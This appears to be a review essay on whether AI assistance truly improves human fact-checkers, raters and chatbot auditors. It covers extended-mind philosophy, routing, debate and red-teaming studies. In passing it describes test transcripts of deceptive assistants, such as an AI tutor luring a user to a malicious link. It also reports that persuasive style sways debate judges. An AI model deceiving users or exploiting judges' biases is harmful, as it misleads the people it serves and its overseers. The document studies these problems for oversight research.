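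By that standard, Ruth is plausibly an extended person, while the tool has taken over all of Carol's work except the typing. Likewise, a program that suggests questions for an auditor to edit may extend her, but an agent that runs a whole audit and gives her the transcripts is more like a colleague. In a workshop talk that Nyholm reports, Chalmers argued that ChatGPT might operate too independently to count as an extension of its user's mind. A later lecture, *Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?*, discusses when such systems could extend the mind.

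Autonomy may not be the whole explanation, though. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can form part of someone's mind. Their examples include a close partner, an accountant, and a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, all of whom are more autonomous than any rating tool. A defender of the autonomy objection could answer that the waiter stores preferences the customer already has, whereas Carol's tool produces judgements she has never made. If so, what matters is whose judgement the output expresses, and a fairly simple program could fail to extend its user's mind for the same reason as a highly autonomous one.

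Pritchard's supporters and critics would agree that a device doesn't become part of a person's mind just because she uses it successfully. *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* notes that nobody wants to say a scientist's mind expands every time she uses an instrument. Technology may make thinking easier without becoming part of it.

### Acting as if able, and deserving credit

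Nyholm compares the Go player to the man in John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an instruction book. Messages in Chinese arrive through a mailbox, and he follows the book to put together replies. People outside may think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand the messages or his replies. Nyholm replaces the book with a program like ChatGPT, and the man still doesn't understand them.

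The comparison fits Carol closely. If a colleague asked her what would have to change for a sentence marked "inaccurate" to become true, she would have to ask the tool, whereas Ruth could answer from the evidence she has just read. The objection therefore applies to Carol's way of using AI but not to Ruth's.

How much this weakens Carol's claim to the ability depends on what intelligence is. Nyholm cites definitions of it as sophisticated behaviour, or as the ability to take the right action at the right time to promote one's goals. These definitions don't mention understanding, so under them someone who reliably behaves as if she had an ability has a stronger claim to have it. Nyholm suggests that people like the Go player become "artificially intelligent" in certain respects, because they behave as an intelligent person would without the natural intelligence that such behaviour normally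 requires.

He then considers two tests of whether AI has truly enhanced someone. The simpler one is whether it enables the person to act in ways that are good or have good effects. Carol passes, since her verdicts are more accurate, and so does the man at the Go board. Nyholm thinks this test may cover only behaviour and leave out too much. The other test is whether the person deserves credit for what they do. Following Hannah Maslen and colleagues, he says that praise typically requires special effort, talent, sacrifice or some other form of excellence. Doing what a program recommends usually shows none of these. Clark gives the similar example of a darts player who always hits the bull's-eye because her darts steer themselves. Anyone who learned this would stop admiring her aim, although she might be skilled at other things, including using such darts.

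Deserving credit for a result is useful evidence of ability, but it is doubtful that ability should be defined that way. A patient whose surgeon replaces her clouded lenses sees better from the first day, though she has done nothing to earn praise for seeing. An expert who gets an easy case right without trying may deserve no praise for it either, but she is still an expert. The test may also be circular, because whether Carol can take credit for the tool's work depends partly on whether the tool is part of her mind, which the test was supposed to help decide. Nyholm recognises this dependence. On his account, a person can take credit for what an AI tool does only if the tool is part of her extended mind and praise can depend on what happens there.

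### Individuals, groups and "artificial" enhancement

Nyholm sets out four ways in which AI might enhance people.

| | AI extends a mind | AI makes it possible to act as if abilities had improved |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person's cognitive capacities improve | One person becomes artificially intelligent in certain respects |
| Group | The shared "corporate mind" of an organised group improves | The group or its members become artificially intelligent in certain respects |

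Ruth may belong in the top left cell, and Carol belongs in the top right. Nyholm concludes that it is easier to become artificially intelligent with AI than to achieve true enhancement, which he thinks requires both an extended mind and deserved credit. When a tool only enables people to act as if they had improved, he calls the result a quasi-enhancement, or an "artificial cognitive enhancement". Espinosa Zárate (2023), in *¿La inteligencia artificial como mejora cognitiva?*, also doubts the common assumption that decision-support systems enhance their users' thinking, and argues that enhancement depends on psychological and social factors as well as the technology.

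Supporters of enhancement have a strong reply, which is that perhaps the group is improved rather than the individual. Some of Searle's critics say that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room does not. One could likewise say that Carol and her tool together can check facts even though Carol cannot. Nyholm finds enhancement more plausible for groups than for individuals, partly because of the philosopher Christian List's idea that a well-organised group can behave intelligently in a way that does not come from any single member's natural intelligence. In that sense a company's intelligence was artificial before it bought any AI, so the contrast between true and artificial enhancement has little force against the claim that Carol's employer is enhanced, though it does count against the claim that Carol is. Nyholm leaves open exactly what follows.

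This is a good description of an organisation that only wants accurate labels. Still, Carol and the tool should count as a team only if they do better together than the tool does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, which suggests that this standard is hard to meet. The group reply also doesn't show that Carol herself has become better at judging. An organisation may improve while none of its members does, and then nobody in it can tell when its new ability has failed.

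### Knowledge gained through a tool

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities or character, which offers a more precise way to distinguish Carol from Ruth. In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler describes a prominent version of this view, on which people know something only if they deserve a kind of credit for reaching the truth through their own abilities. Its supporters have typically assumed that those abilities are inside the head.

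Pritchard (2018) drops that assumption in *Extended virtue epistemology*. He argues that a tool can contribute to a person's own cognitive ability if it is sufficiently integrated with the rest of their thinking. The person does not need to have reasons ready for trusting the tool, just as people rely on their eyesight without being able to explain why it is reliable. But integration does involve feedback. For example, what people see prompts memories, which affect where they look next. When sight and memory conflict, people adjust one or the other or wait for more evidence.

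Ruth's use of her tool can work like this. If a quotation contradicts what she remembers, she may search again, and what she finds may change how she reads the next quotation. Carol enters the displayed verdict even when it conflicts with what she remembers. Carol looked like the better candidate for an extended mind on the test of automatic endorsement, but Ruth is clearly ahead on Pritchard's test of integration. On his account, Ruth only has to respond when something doesn't fit, and she doesn't need to be constantly suspicious.

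Carol might still gain knowledge from her tool. Clark discusses another of Pritchard's examples, in which Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions. The stranger is reliable, and Pritchard says Jenny now knows the way, even though much of the credit belongs to someone else. He assumes she would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed an obvious falsehood. If Carol would likewise refuse an absurd verdict, she may know from the tool's verdict that a sentence is inaccurate. But this would not give her the ability to check facts, just as Jenny's directions would not enable her to find her way around the next town.

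Pritchard also argues that abilities can include technology, but intellectual virtues such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness cannot. He imagines a device that questions its user whenever she shows signs of judging too hastily. In time she may use it so fluently that it becomes part of an extended ability to avoid hasty judgements. But she could use it out of habit, without caring much about the truth. To have the virtue, she must want the truth and have formed her own view of why the device helps her reach it. She then uses the device as an instrument and deserves almost all the credit.

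If Pritchard is right, meeting one of Nyholm's two requirements for true enhancement makes it harder to meet the other. The more thought an evaluator gives to when and why she should rely on a tool, the more credit she deserves, but the less the tool is part of her mind. A rater who has learned when to rely on her quotation finder and when to search for herself may therefore not count as enhanced, even though she has become better at her job. It seems more reasonable that a tool can help someone become a better evaluator without being part of her mind.

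The remaining disagreement is about what to ask of people. In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard describes a natural view that education aims to improve what students can do unaided, so technology is at best a means to that end. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether students should take exams with or without their extenders, and add that removing a deeply integrated tool for a test might be unethical. Pritchard himself worries about a child who can call up any fact through a wearable device but never questions those facts or uses them to investigate anything. He grants that she knows a great deal but thinks her education has failed.

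## How AI help changes raters' verdicts

A rater's score with an AI tool depends on how often the tool is right, and on how well she does in the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong:

assisted accuracy = a·R + (1 − a)·W

Here a is the tool's accuracy, R is the rater's accuracy on the cases the tool gets right, and W is her accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. She has the tool in all of these cases, so the formula doesn't describe how well she would do without it.

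### Two ways to score 80%

Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and raters working alone are right 70% of the time, both on cases the tool gets right and on cases it gets wrong. One rater starts copying most of the tool's verdicts, while another uses the tool to judge both kinds of case better.

| | Tool right (80% of cases) | Tool wrong (20% of cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rater alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
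| The rater who mostly copies | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| The rater who judges better | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The tool's effect on the two raters looks the same in the last column, but their results would differ on harder material. If the tool were right only half the time and the raters kept the same habits, the copier's accuracy would fall to 65%, which is worse than she managed alone, while the other rater would still score 80%.

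W is a better measure than R of whether her judging has improved, because copying the AI's verdicts can also raise R. When there are only two possible verdicts, copying lowers W, because copying a wrong verdict always produces a wrong answer.

The formula also shows how the effect of copying depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool is right 80% of the time, each point of accuracy a rater gains on cases it gets right offsets four points lost on cases it gets wrong. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, each point gained offsets only one and a half points lost. The same display could therefore raise accuracy on easy material but not on hard material.

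Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the consequences for yes-or-no decisions. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow half of its recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad, so they are right 50% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, so they catch every one of the AI's mistakes but also reject more than half of its good advice. With the second, people follow 90% of the recommendations and catch none of the mistakes. Accuracy is the same with both, even though W is 100% with the first and zero with the second.

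Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that people who can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones will, on average, never do better than the AI alone. Someone who follows a 70%-accurate AI seven times out of ten, at random, can expect to score 58%, compared with 70% if she always followed it. As the AI improves, people have less room to improve on its accuracy. If it is right 90% of the time, they must follow more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it.

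### Giving raters the cases the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues read the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as showing that people working with an AI are more likely to add something when they are better at the task than the AI. Results for CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, fit this pattern. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual human reviewers, and people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

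To get around this, Jain and colleagues used routing to find the sentences on which their fact-checking model was worse than the raters, although it was better overall. They then tested whether the model could still help people check those sentences.

The study began with 1,918 sentences from real replies by Google's Gemini chatbot. The raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, which had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the raters of each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

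The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the sentences. It got 60.5% of these right, while the raters' majority vote got 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Giving those 280 sentences to the raters accounts for the rise to 89.3% with routing. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

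### What to put on the rater's screen

The next experiment split people into ten groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group worked without the tool. Eight groups saw different parts of its output, and one saw a debate, with one argument from the tool that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Everyone with the tool also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

This was a hard test for the tool because its verdicts on the 280 sentences were less accurate than the raters' own. The table gives some of the results.

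| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | Where the tool was right | Where the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the tool | 67.3% or 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | Clearly worse |
| The same with a confidence score | No clear change | 84% | Clearly worse |
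| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper reports a score for raters without the tool of 69.3% next to the main chart but 67.3% in the statistical appendix, so search results with quotations (the "evidence" condition) added either four or six points. The scores for right and wrong cases add up to about 67.3%, so they can't explain the higher figure.

Evidence was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Raters scored eight points higher where the tool's verdict was right and 2.5 points higher where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The raters had no verdict to copy, and W did not fall, so the most likely explanation is that the quotations helped them judge. This is a gain in what raters could do while using the tool, like that of Ruth, the invented rater who works from quotations.

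Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in their split. They sorted sentences by whether the tool's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was good. The tool may have found sound quotations but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who did well on such a sentence had good evidence, so her success doesn't show how she would cope with misleading quotations.

Adding reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 86% where the tool was right, but their overall score was only 69.8%. From these figures, the formula gives a W, the accuracy where the tool was wrong, of roughly 45%, compared with 61.5% for people without help. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the raters gained about 15 points on the three-fifths of sentences the tool got right and lost about 16 on the rest.

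Showing raters the AI's verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the verdict, the drop was not quite statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that showing the verdict alone is safe.

Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem. In another test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly wage if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. The bonus seems to have made people try harder, since those without the tool improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences it would have got wrong. But people who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than people with the same bonus but no tool. With the bonus, evidence no longer gave a statistically clear advantage, at 72.4% against 68.9%.

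Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than with none, so they produced fewer labels per hour. Search results alone slowed them most. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters who saw evidence may have followed the links and read the pages. If so, the extra time may be part of the reason evidence worked.

### From 89.3% to 91.3%

The ten-condition experiment collected too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues reran the evidence condition with 264 people. Individually, these raters got 75.1% of the 280 sentences right, and their majority vote got 84.5%. Combining that vote with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set.

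This is the study's best result, and it beats the AI alone, the raters alone and routing to unaided raters. But the comparison with unaided raters is not quite fair. The 89.3% came from the first wave of the study, while the 91.3% came from a later wave that was open to everyone who had taken part before. The later raters had evidence on their screens, but many may also have had more practice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that experience could be one reason for the high score. The two-point difference therefore can't all be attributed to the evidence.

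Much of the improvement also came from voting. The individual raters in this wave were less accurate than the AI is on the full set, and only slightly more accurate than the raters who saw evidence in the ten-condition experiment.

### When the raters had more experience

A final wave tested four conditions, with around 470 people in each, on all 1,918 sentences. People without the tool scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the sentences the AI was unsure about, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%.

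Evidence no longer made a measurable difference, perhaps because the more experienced raters were finding the same pages themselves. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Following the tool could reduce the raters' accuracy more than before, since copying its verdicts would have scored 60.5% on those sentences.

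Sending the uncertain sentences to human raters still beat using the AI alone when the raters had AI help. The overall figure was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with raters who saw evidence, and 88.9% with raters who saw the fullest display, so the organisation would have done better by switching that display off.

The rise in unaided accuracy is a rare measurement of what raters can do without the tool, and it is tempting to conclude that working with AI had trained them. The study can't show this, because at least three explanations fit:

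- Practice. Many of the raters had probably checked sentences before, in earlier waves or for other teams at the company, and people tend to improve at a task they repeat.
- Earlier assistance. Some had used the tool in a previous wave, and people could join more than one condition of the last wave. A rater in the unaided group might have learned from the tool's quotations a week before, or picked up bad habits from its verdicts.
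- Selection. The people who kept coming back may have been better at the work or more interested in it from the start. The average can then rise even if no individual improves.

Jain and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a history of assisted or unassisted practice, and they did not report how the same individuals performed before and after. Either would have helped, but without random assignment, the wave cannot be used to estimate the Epistemic Transfer Effect.

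The wave is still informative for choosing a tool, because a display that helps newcomers can become useless or even harmful once they know the job. One trial at the start of a project therefore isn't enough to choose a display.

### Other tasks, and weaker results

These results all come from one task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which Jain also directed, tried similar methods on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included difficult science questions, questions about long stories, questions that needed several web searches, and transcripts in which the rater had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the raters were again recruited online.

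Routing was barely more accurate than the AI alone. On the 952 items used for the final test, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, the raters' majority vote 49.9%, and the best form of routing 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points is about four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the result is compatible with a small benefit or with none.

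Routing faced two obstacles. The AI was wrong and the raters right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have added at most about nine points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were. In the fact-checking study, people were clearly better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low, but here the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

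In such cases, confidence may be the wrong basis for assigning items to people or the AI. In one set of transcripts, people tended to notice when an assistant was coaxing a user into giving away someone's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Dividing the work by type of threat might be better, although this pattern comes from a small number of items.

Xu and colleagues also tested assistance, using the items where the AI was least confident. Raters saw the two answers the AI rated most likely, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. Their accuracy on the 122 test items was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for raters who did not see the suggestions. The AI alone scored 37.7%.

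| | Number of items | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's own answer wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All items | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

These figures do fit the formula. Weighted by the number of items, improvement on items the AI got right contributes 6.6 points of the increase, and improvement on items it got wrong contributes 3.3. Only the first improvement is statistically reliable. Most of the gain therefore came from people adopting correct suggestions, and it made them about as accurate as the AI, but not more accurate.

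People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people who took a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time (presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct), and people who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

That is a weaker finding than the one in the fact-checking study. Raters without suggestions got only 19.3% of these items right, so on average following the AI did not reduce the number of correct answers. The 61% shows how readily people accept bad advice, but not how much harm the advice does. The advice did do harm on 15 of the 191 items for which the researchers collected assisted answers. On those 15, neither suggestion was correct, the unaided majority was right, and the majority of people with suggestions was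 wrong.

Xu and colleagues read through the items to see when suggestions helped. With a long story, a suggested answer told people what to look for, and they could check it by finding the passage. Suggestions did damage on tedious problems, such as working out whether a deeply nested logical expression is true. A patient person can solve these alone, but a ready-made answer is a tempting way out. People also seemed to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. (Auditors can anchor on an AI's suggestions too.)

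Raters in the "unassisted" group could search the web and even use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the comparison is between having this particular display and not having it. The gain also shrank from about ten points to just over three when the researchers took the raters' majority vote on each item (35.2% without the display, 38.5% with it).

### When the AI divides up the job

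In another condition of the same study, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person, and then put together the final verdict. This is not quite assistance in the sense used so far, because the AI gave the verdict. The approach was promising because Vaccaro and colleagues had found that dividing the work tends to go with better results.

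The final answers were right 26.3% of the time, slightly less often than answers from people working without help. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, though the groups are small. On questions that need several separate facts, majority-vote accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On questions about long stories, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI passed almost none of the smaller questions to people, so the raters can hardly have caused that gain.

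On the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI assisting the raters turned this into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person could have answered her share of the questions perfectly without helping to settle that, and might not have known that it was what the exercise was meant to find out.

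R and W do not capture this kind of failure, since they describe how a person responds to help with a case she can see. A rater given two bad suggestions can reject both because she still has the transcript and the question in front of her. She has much less information to judge by once the AI has decided what the question is.

### Hearing both sides

Debate is meant to deal with over-reliance by having two equally able AI systems argue for different answers while the rater decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an able opponent is looking for flaws.

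Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and report mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but it did not consistently help judges who had the same information. The debate condition in the fact-checking study fits this pattern, since raters could search the web themselves. They did not over-rely on the tool, but they did no better where one of its arguments should have helped. Their accuracy was 64.9%, significantly lower than that of raters who saw only evidence. However, this was a rough version of debate, because Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue both sides. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition, so they may have ignored it.

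Carro and colleagues ran five versions of a debate experiment, with 507 participants in total, on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

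Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A separate group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy was effectively unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The 16-point increase is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much debate helps. Anyone choosing at random between two statements will be right about half the time. The debate group started almost nine points below that level, so its average would have been expected to rise by that much even if its members had ignored the arguments and guessed at random. Its final score of 57.6% is only slightly better than chance.

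The single adviser also makes a weak comparison. Carro and colleagues had it defend the true statement in half the runs and the false one in the other half, whereas no company would buy a rating tool that was wrong half the time. This made a in the formula about 50%, so a person who believed everything the adviser said would have scored about 50%, close to what the group achieved. The experiment gives some reason to prefer debate to an adviser that may be arguing for either side, which is a concern if the AI can't be trusted. It doesn't show that debate is better than a tool that is usually right, or than a page of good quotations.

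*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compared debate with a single adviser, using claims about COVID-19. Judges were more accurate with debate, and the benefit was greatest among judges whose views already matched the scientific consensus. For sceptical judges, debate mainly reduced overconfidence. If that holds for other subjects, debate may least help raters whose starting beliefs are most mistaken.

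Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had read. After the debate, some participants answered a question about a different aspect of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the debated question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the plausible range for the figure was 49% to 67%, which includes chance, and people answered straight after reading. Even a clearer result would have shown that they had learned about supersonic aircraft, not that they had become better at judging arguments.

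Pooling the judges' verdicts improved accuracy more than the debate alone. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An organisation with several judges per case may therefore do best to keep them apart and count their votes, which also keeps one judge's mistake from spreading to the others.

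Judges can benefit from debate only if they respond to the quality of the arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that persuasive stylistic devices shifted people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Developers who trained debaters on such verdicts would reward them for using these devices as well as for telling the truth.

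## How AI help changes auditors' speed, coverage and findings

Unlike a rater, an auditor chooses what to test and writes a report that other people act on, so an AI tool can separately affect her choice of tests, her judgement of the results and her report. It might suggest good tests but misjudge the replies, or draft a persuasive report that presents acceptable behaviour as a failure.

When researchers don't have a complete list of failures, they count how many auditors find and measure how widely they search. Both numbers can rise without the audit getting better. An auditor who records harmless replies as failures will report more failures, and one who tries many kinds of test badly will score higher on coverage.

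### Twelve minutes with and without AI

Park and colleagues asked 71 students on one university course to audit a shopping chatbot twice, for 12 minutes each. Most had never done this kind of testing. They worked alone in one round, and in the other AI agents suggested test messages ("probes"), flagged possible failures and drafted the report. 35 students started without AI and 36 started with it, to balance the effects of practice.

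| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Auditors with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure targeted per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

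A probe was successful if the auditor judged that it had exposed a failure. Thirty students had a higher success rate with AI, six had a lower one, and 35 found no failures in either round.

The AI might still be able to help those 35 students. With AI, about one probe in six succeeded, and students sent four or five each. At that rate, a student who sends four probes will find nothing in almost half of all rounds, so a longer session might have distinguished the unlucky students from those the tool didn't help.

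The increase in coverage is less impressive than the increase in successes. With AI, students sent 25% more probes and tried 24% more product categories and about 32% more strategies, so much of the wider coverage may come simply from sending more probes. The increase in types of failure found was too small to be statistically reliable.

Even without AI, the students as a group had tried every strategy and targeted every type of failure. With AI, more of them tried each strategy, and the median number of users per strategy rose from 10 to between 21 and 22. A company with one or two auditors would therefore gain more from AI help than a company that pools the work of many, because each auditor would search more widely. The larger team would mostly repeat tests it already covers, which is useful if a strategy only works occasionally.

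### Whose verdict counted

Nobody independently checked whether the successful probes had exposed real failures. Park and colleagues used an AI model to extract each auditor's conclusion from their comments and final report. In the assisted round, the agents often wrote that report, and auditors submitted 150 of the 160 drafts without changing a word. The agents' opinions could therefore have influenced the number of successes that the researchers used to evaluate the agents.

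Park and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say the higher success rate may reflect how auditors interpreted the replies as well as what they asked, and they recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which round they came from. Until someone does that, the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% shows that auditors reported more failures but is only moderate evidence that they found more.

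The figures on how auditors used the failure detector are also hard to interpret. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted replies. In those cases, auditors entered the same type of failure as the detector 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. These high match rates don't necessarily show that auditors accepted the detector's judgment, because only 51 replies counted as successes. In at least 224 of the flagged cases, the auditor's text did not conclude that the chatbot had failed. Perhaps auditors left the detector's label in place to describe what they had been testing, even when they thought the chatbot had not failed.

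Severity ratings have a similar problem. Auditors rated 43% of assisted replies "high" or "critical", compared with 14% of unassisted ones, and in both rounds far more replies got these ratings than were successes. Someone who reads only the severity column would think the same chatbot was much more dangerous when the auditors had AI help.

Some students said the detector flagged problems they would have missed, and others said it flagged harmless replies. One student said of the assisted round, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

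### Did auditors learn to write better probes?

In the assisted round, 33 students used only suggested probes, 21 used only their own, and 17 used both. Suggested probes succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for self-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Probes that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time (17 of 132) in the assisted round, against 4.4% (11 of 248) in the unassisted round. Since the AI wrote neither set, this is the study's best hint that the tool improved the auditors themselves. Some students' comments support this reading. One said it became "a lot easier to come up with my own prompts" after some practice with the suggestions.

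Selection could produce the same figures. Without AI, all 71 students had to write their own probes, including those who had no ideas. With AI, those students could use suggestions instead, and only 38 wrote any probes themselves. Suppose half the students write probes that succeed 8% of the time, and the other half write the same number but succeed 1% of the time. The average is 4.5%. If the weaker half switch to suggestions, the success rate of self-written probes rises to 8%, although nobody has improved. The same can happen with one student who writes a probe when she has a good idea and otherwise takes a suggestion.

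Third, the standard for success may have changed. The detector and the report drafter also worked on conversations that auditors started with their own probes, so the same reply might have counted as a failure in the assisted round but not in the unassisted one.

The order of the rounds could help separate learning from selection. If students learned from the suggestions, those who had the AI first should have done better in their unassisted round than those who started unassisted. Selection couldn't produce that difference, because everyone wrote all their own probes in the unassisted round. Park and colleagues balanced the order but did not report this comparison.

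It probably would not have answered the question anyway, because the unassisted round had only 11 successes. Even if the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a split of nine to two, or a more uneven one, about 7% of the time. A larger study could answer the question, but if its rounds were also back to back, it would show only what auditors retain for a few minutes.

### Searching where the tool points

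Even a rejected AI suggestion can narrow an auditor's search. Of the students who audited the chatbot, 24 said the suggestions helped them consider tests they might not have imagined. But six described anchoring, in which the AI's examples shaped what they tried next. One student began writing probes in the same style as the suggestions. Another said they were a useful starting point but helped less when the student already had a clear idea.

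Anchoring also complicates the idea that students learned from the AI. An auditor who picks up a style that works will succeed more often, but she may stop trying the odd questions that only she would have thought of. If everyone in an organisation uses the same tool, each auditor could become more successful while their searches become more alike. The study was too short to test this.

Anchoring was much clearer among programmers reviewing code for faults, which is a similar kind of search. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Some worked alone, some received a review by ChatGPT, and some received a list of all the planted faults, which they were told was automatically generated.

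Developers who worked alone commented on widely different parts of the code. Those who started from either kind of automated review mostly kept to the places it mentioned. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and reported more minor faults than developers without help, but no more serious ones. Developers with ChatGPT's review had more reason to look elsewhere than those with the complete list, because ChatGPT could miss planted faults, but both groups searched in much the same way.

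In radiology, researchers can study where people search by tracking their eyes. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung images, found a strong association between how much of an image readers cover and how often they make correct detections. A tool that draws the eye to one spot might therefore cause readers to miss things elsewhere.

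In a small pilot study, AI help instead increased coverage. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a growth, the radiologists looked at the growth 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They always read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. Matsumoto and colleagues also discuss a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which found that AI support reduced coverage while accuracy improved.

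AI help can also improve coverage without reducing missed failures. The set included 12 X-rays that showed a growth but on which the AI drew no box. One radiologist found eight of these growths without AI and only two with it. The other two radiologists did slightly better with it. Twelve images are too few to establish a rate, but this is the right kind of test for anchoring because it compares how many known faults people find with and without a tool that misses them. Nobody has yet run such a test with chatbot auditors on a useful scale.

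### What the people who act on an audit want to know

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for an e-commerce platform. In sessions of about an hour, each tried the audit tool, read some of the students' records, and explored a dashboard summarising all the findings.

The practitioners all wanted an overview first but disagreed about what to look at next. One started with the most common type of failure and asked whether the cause was the model or a missing content filter. Another looked for privacy and fairness problems, which her team would escalate however rare they were. A third prioritized severity over frequency. Auditors' severity ratings often matched the detector's, so a practitioner who sorts findings by severity would largely be relying on the AI's ratings, perhaps without knowing it.

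The practitioners also wanted to know what the audit had covered, how each finding had come about, and whether they could repeat a successful test after fixing the chatbot. A record of the probes that found no problem is useful because a list of failures alone doesn't show whether ten failures came from 20 attempts or 2,000, and the two cases call for different responses.

Their concerns extended to the auditing agents. They asked whether the suggested tests were up to date, and one worried that AI-written prompts "converge upon averages". If the number of failures drops between two audits, the chatbot may have improved, or the agent that suggests tests may have become stale. One practitioner described the change in her own work: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." A red team tests a system by attacking it. Managing agents that do so requires someone who can tell a weak test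 from a strong one, and a person who approves drafts all day may get little practice at that. (Who answers for a report that the auditor approved but didn't write is a separate problem.)

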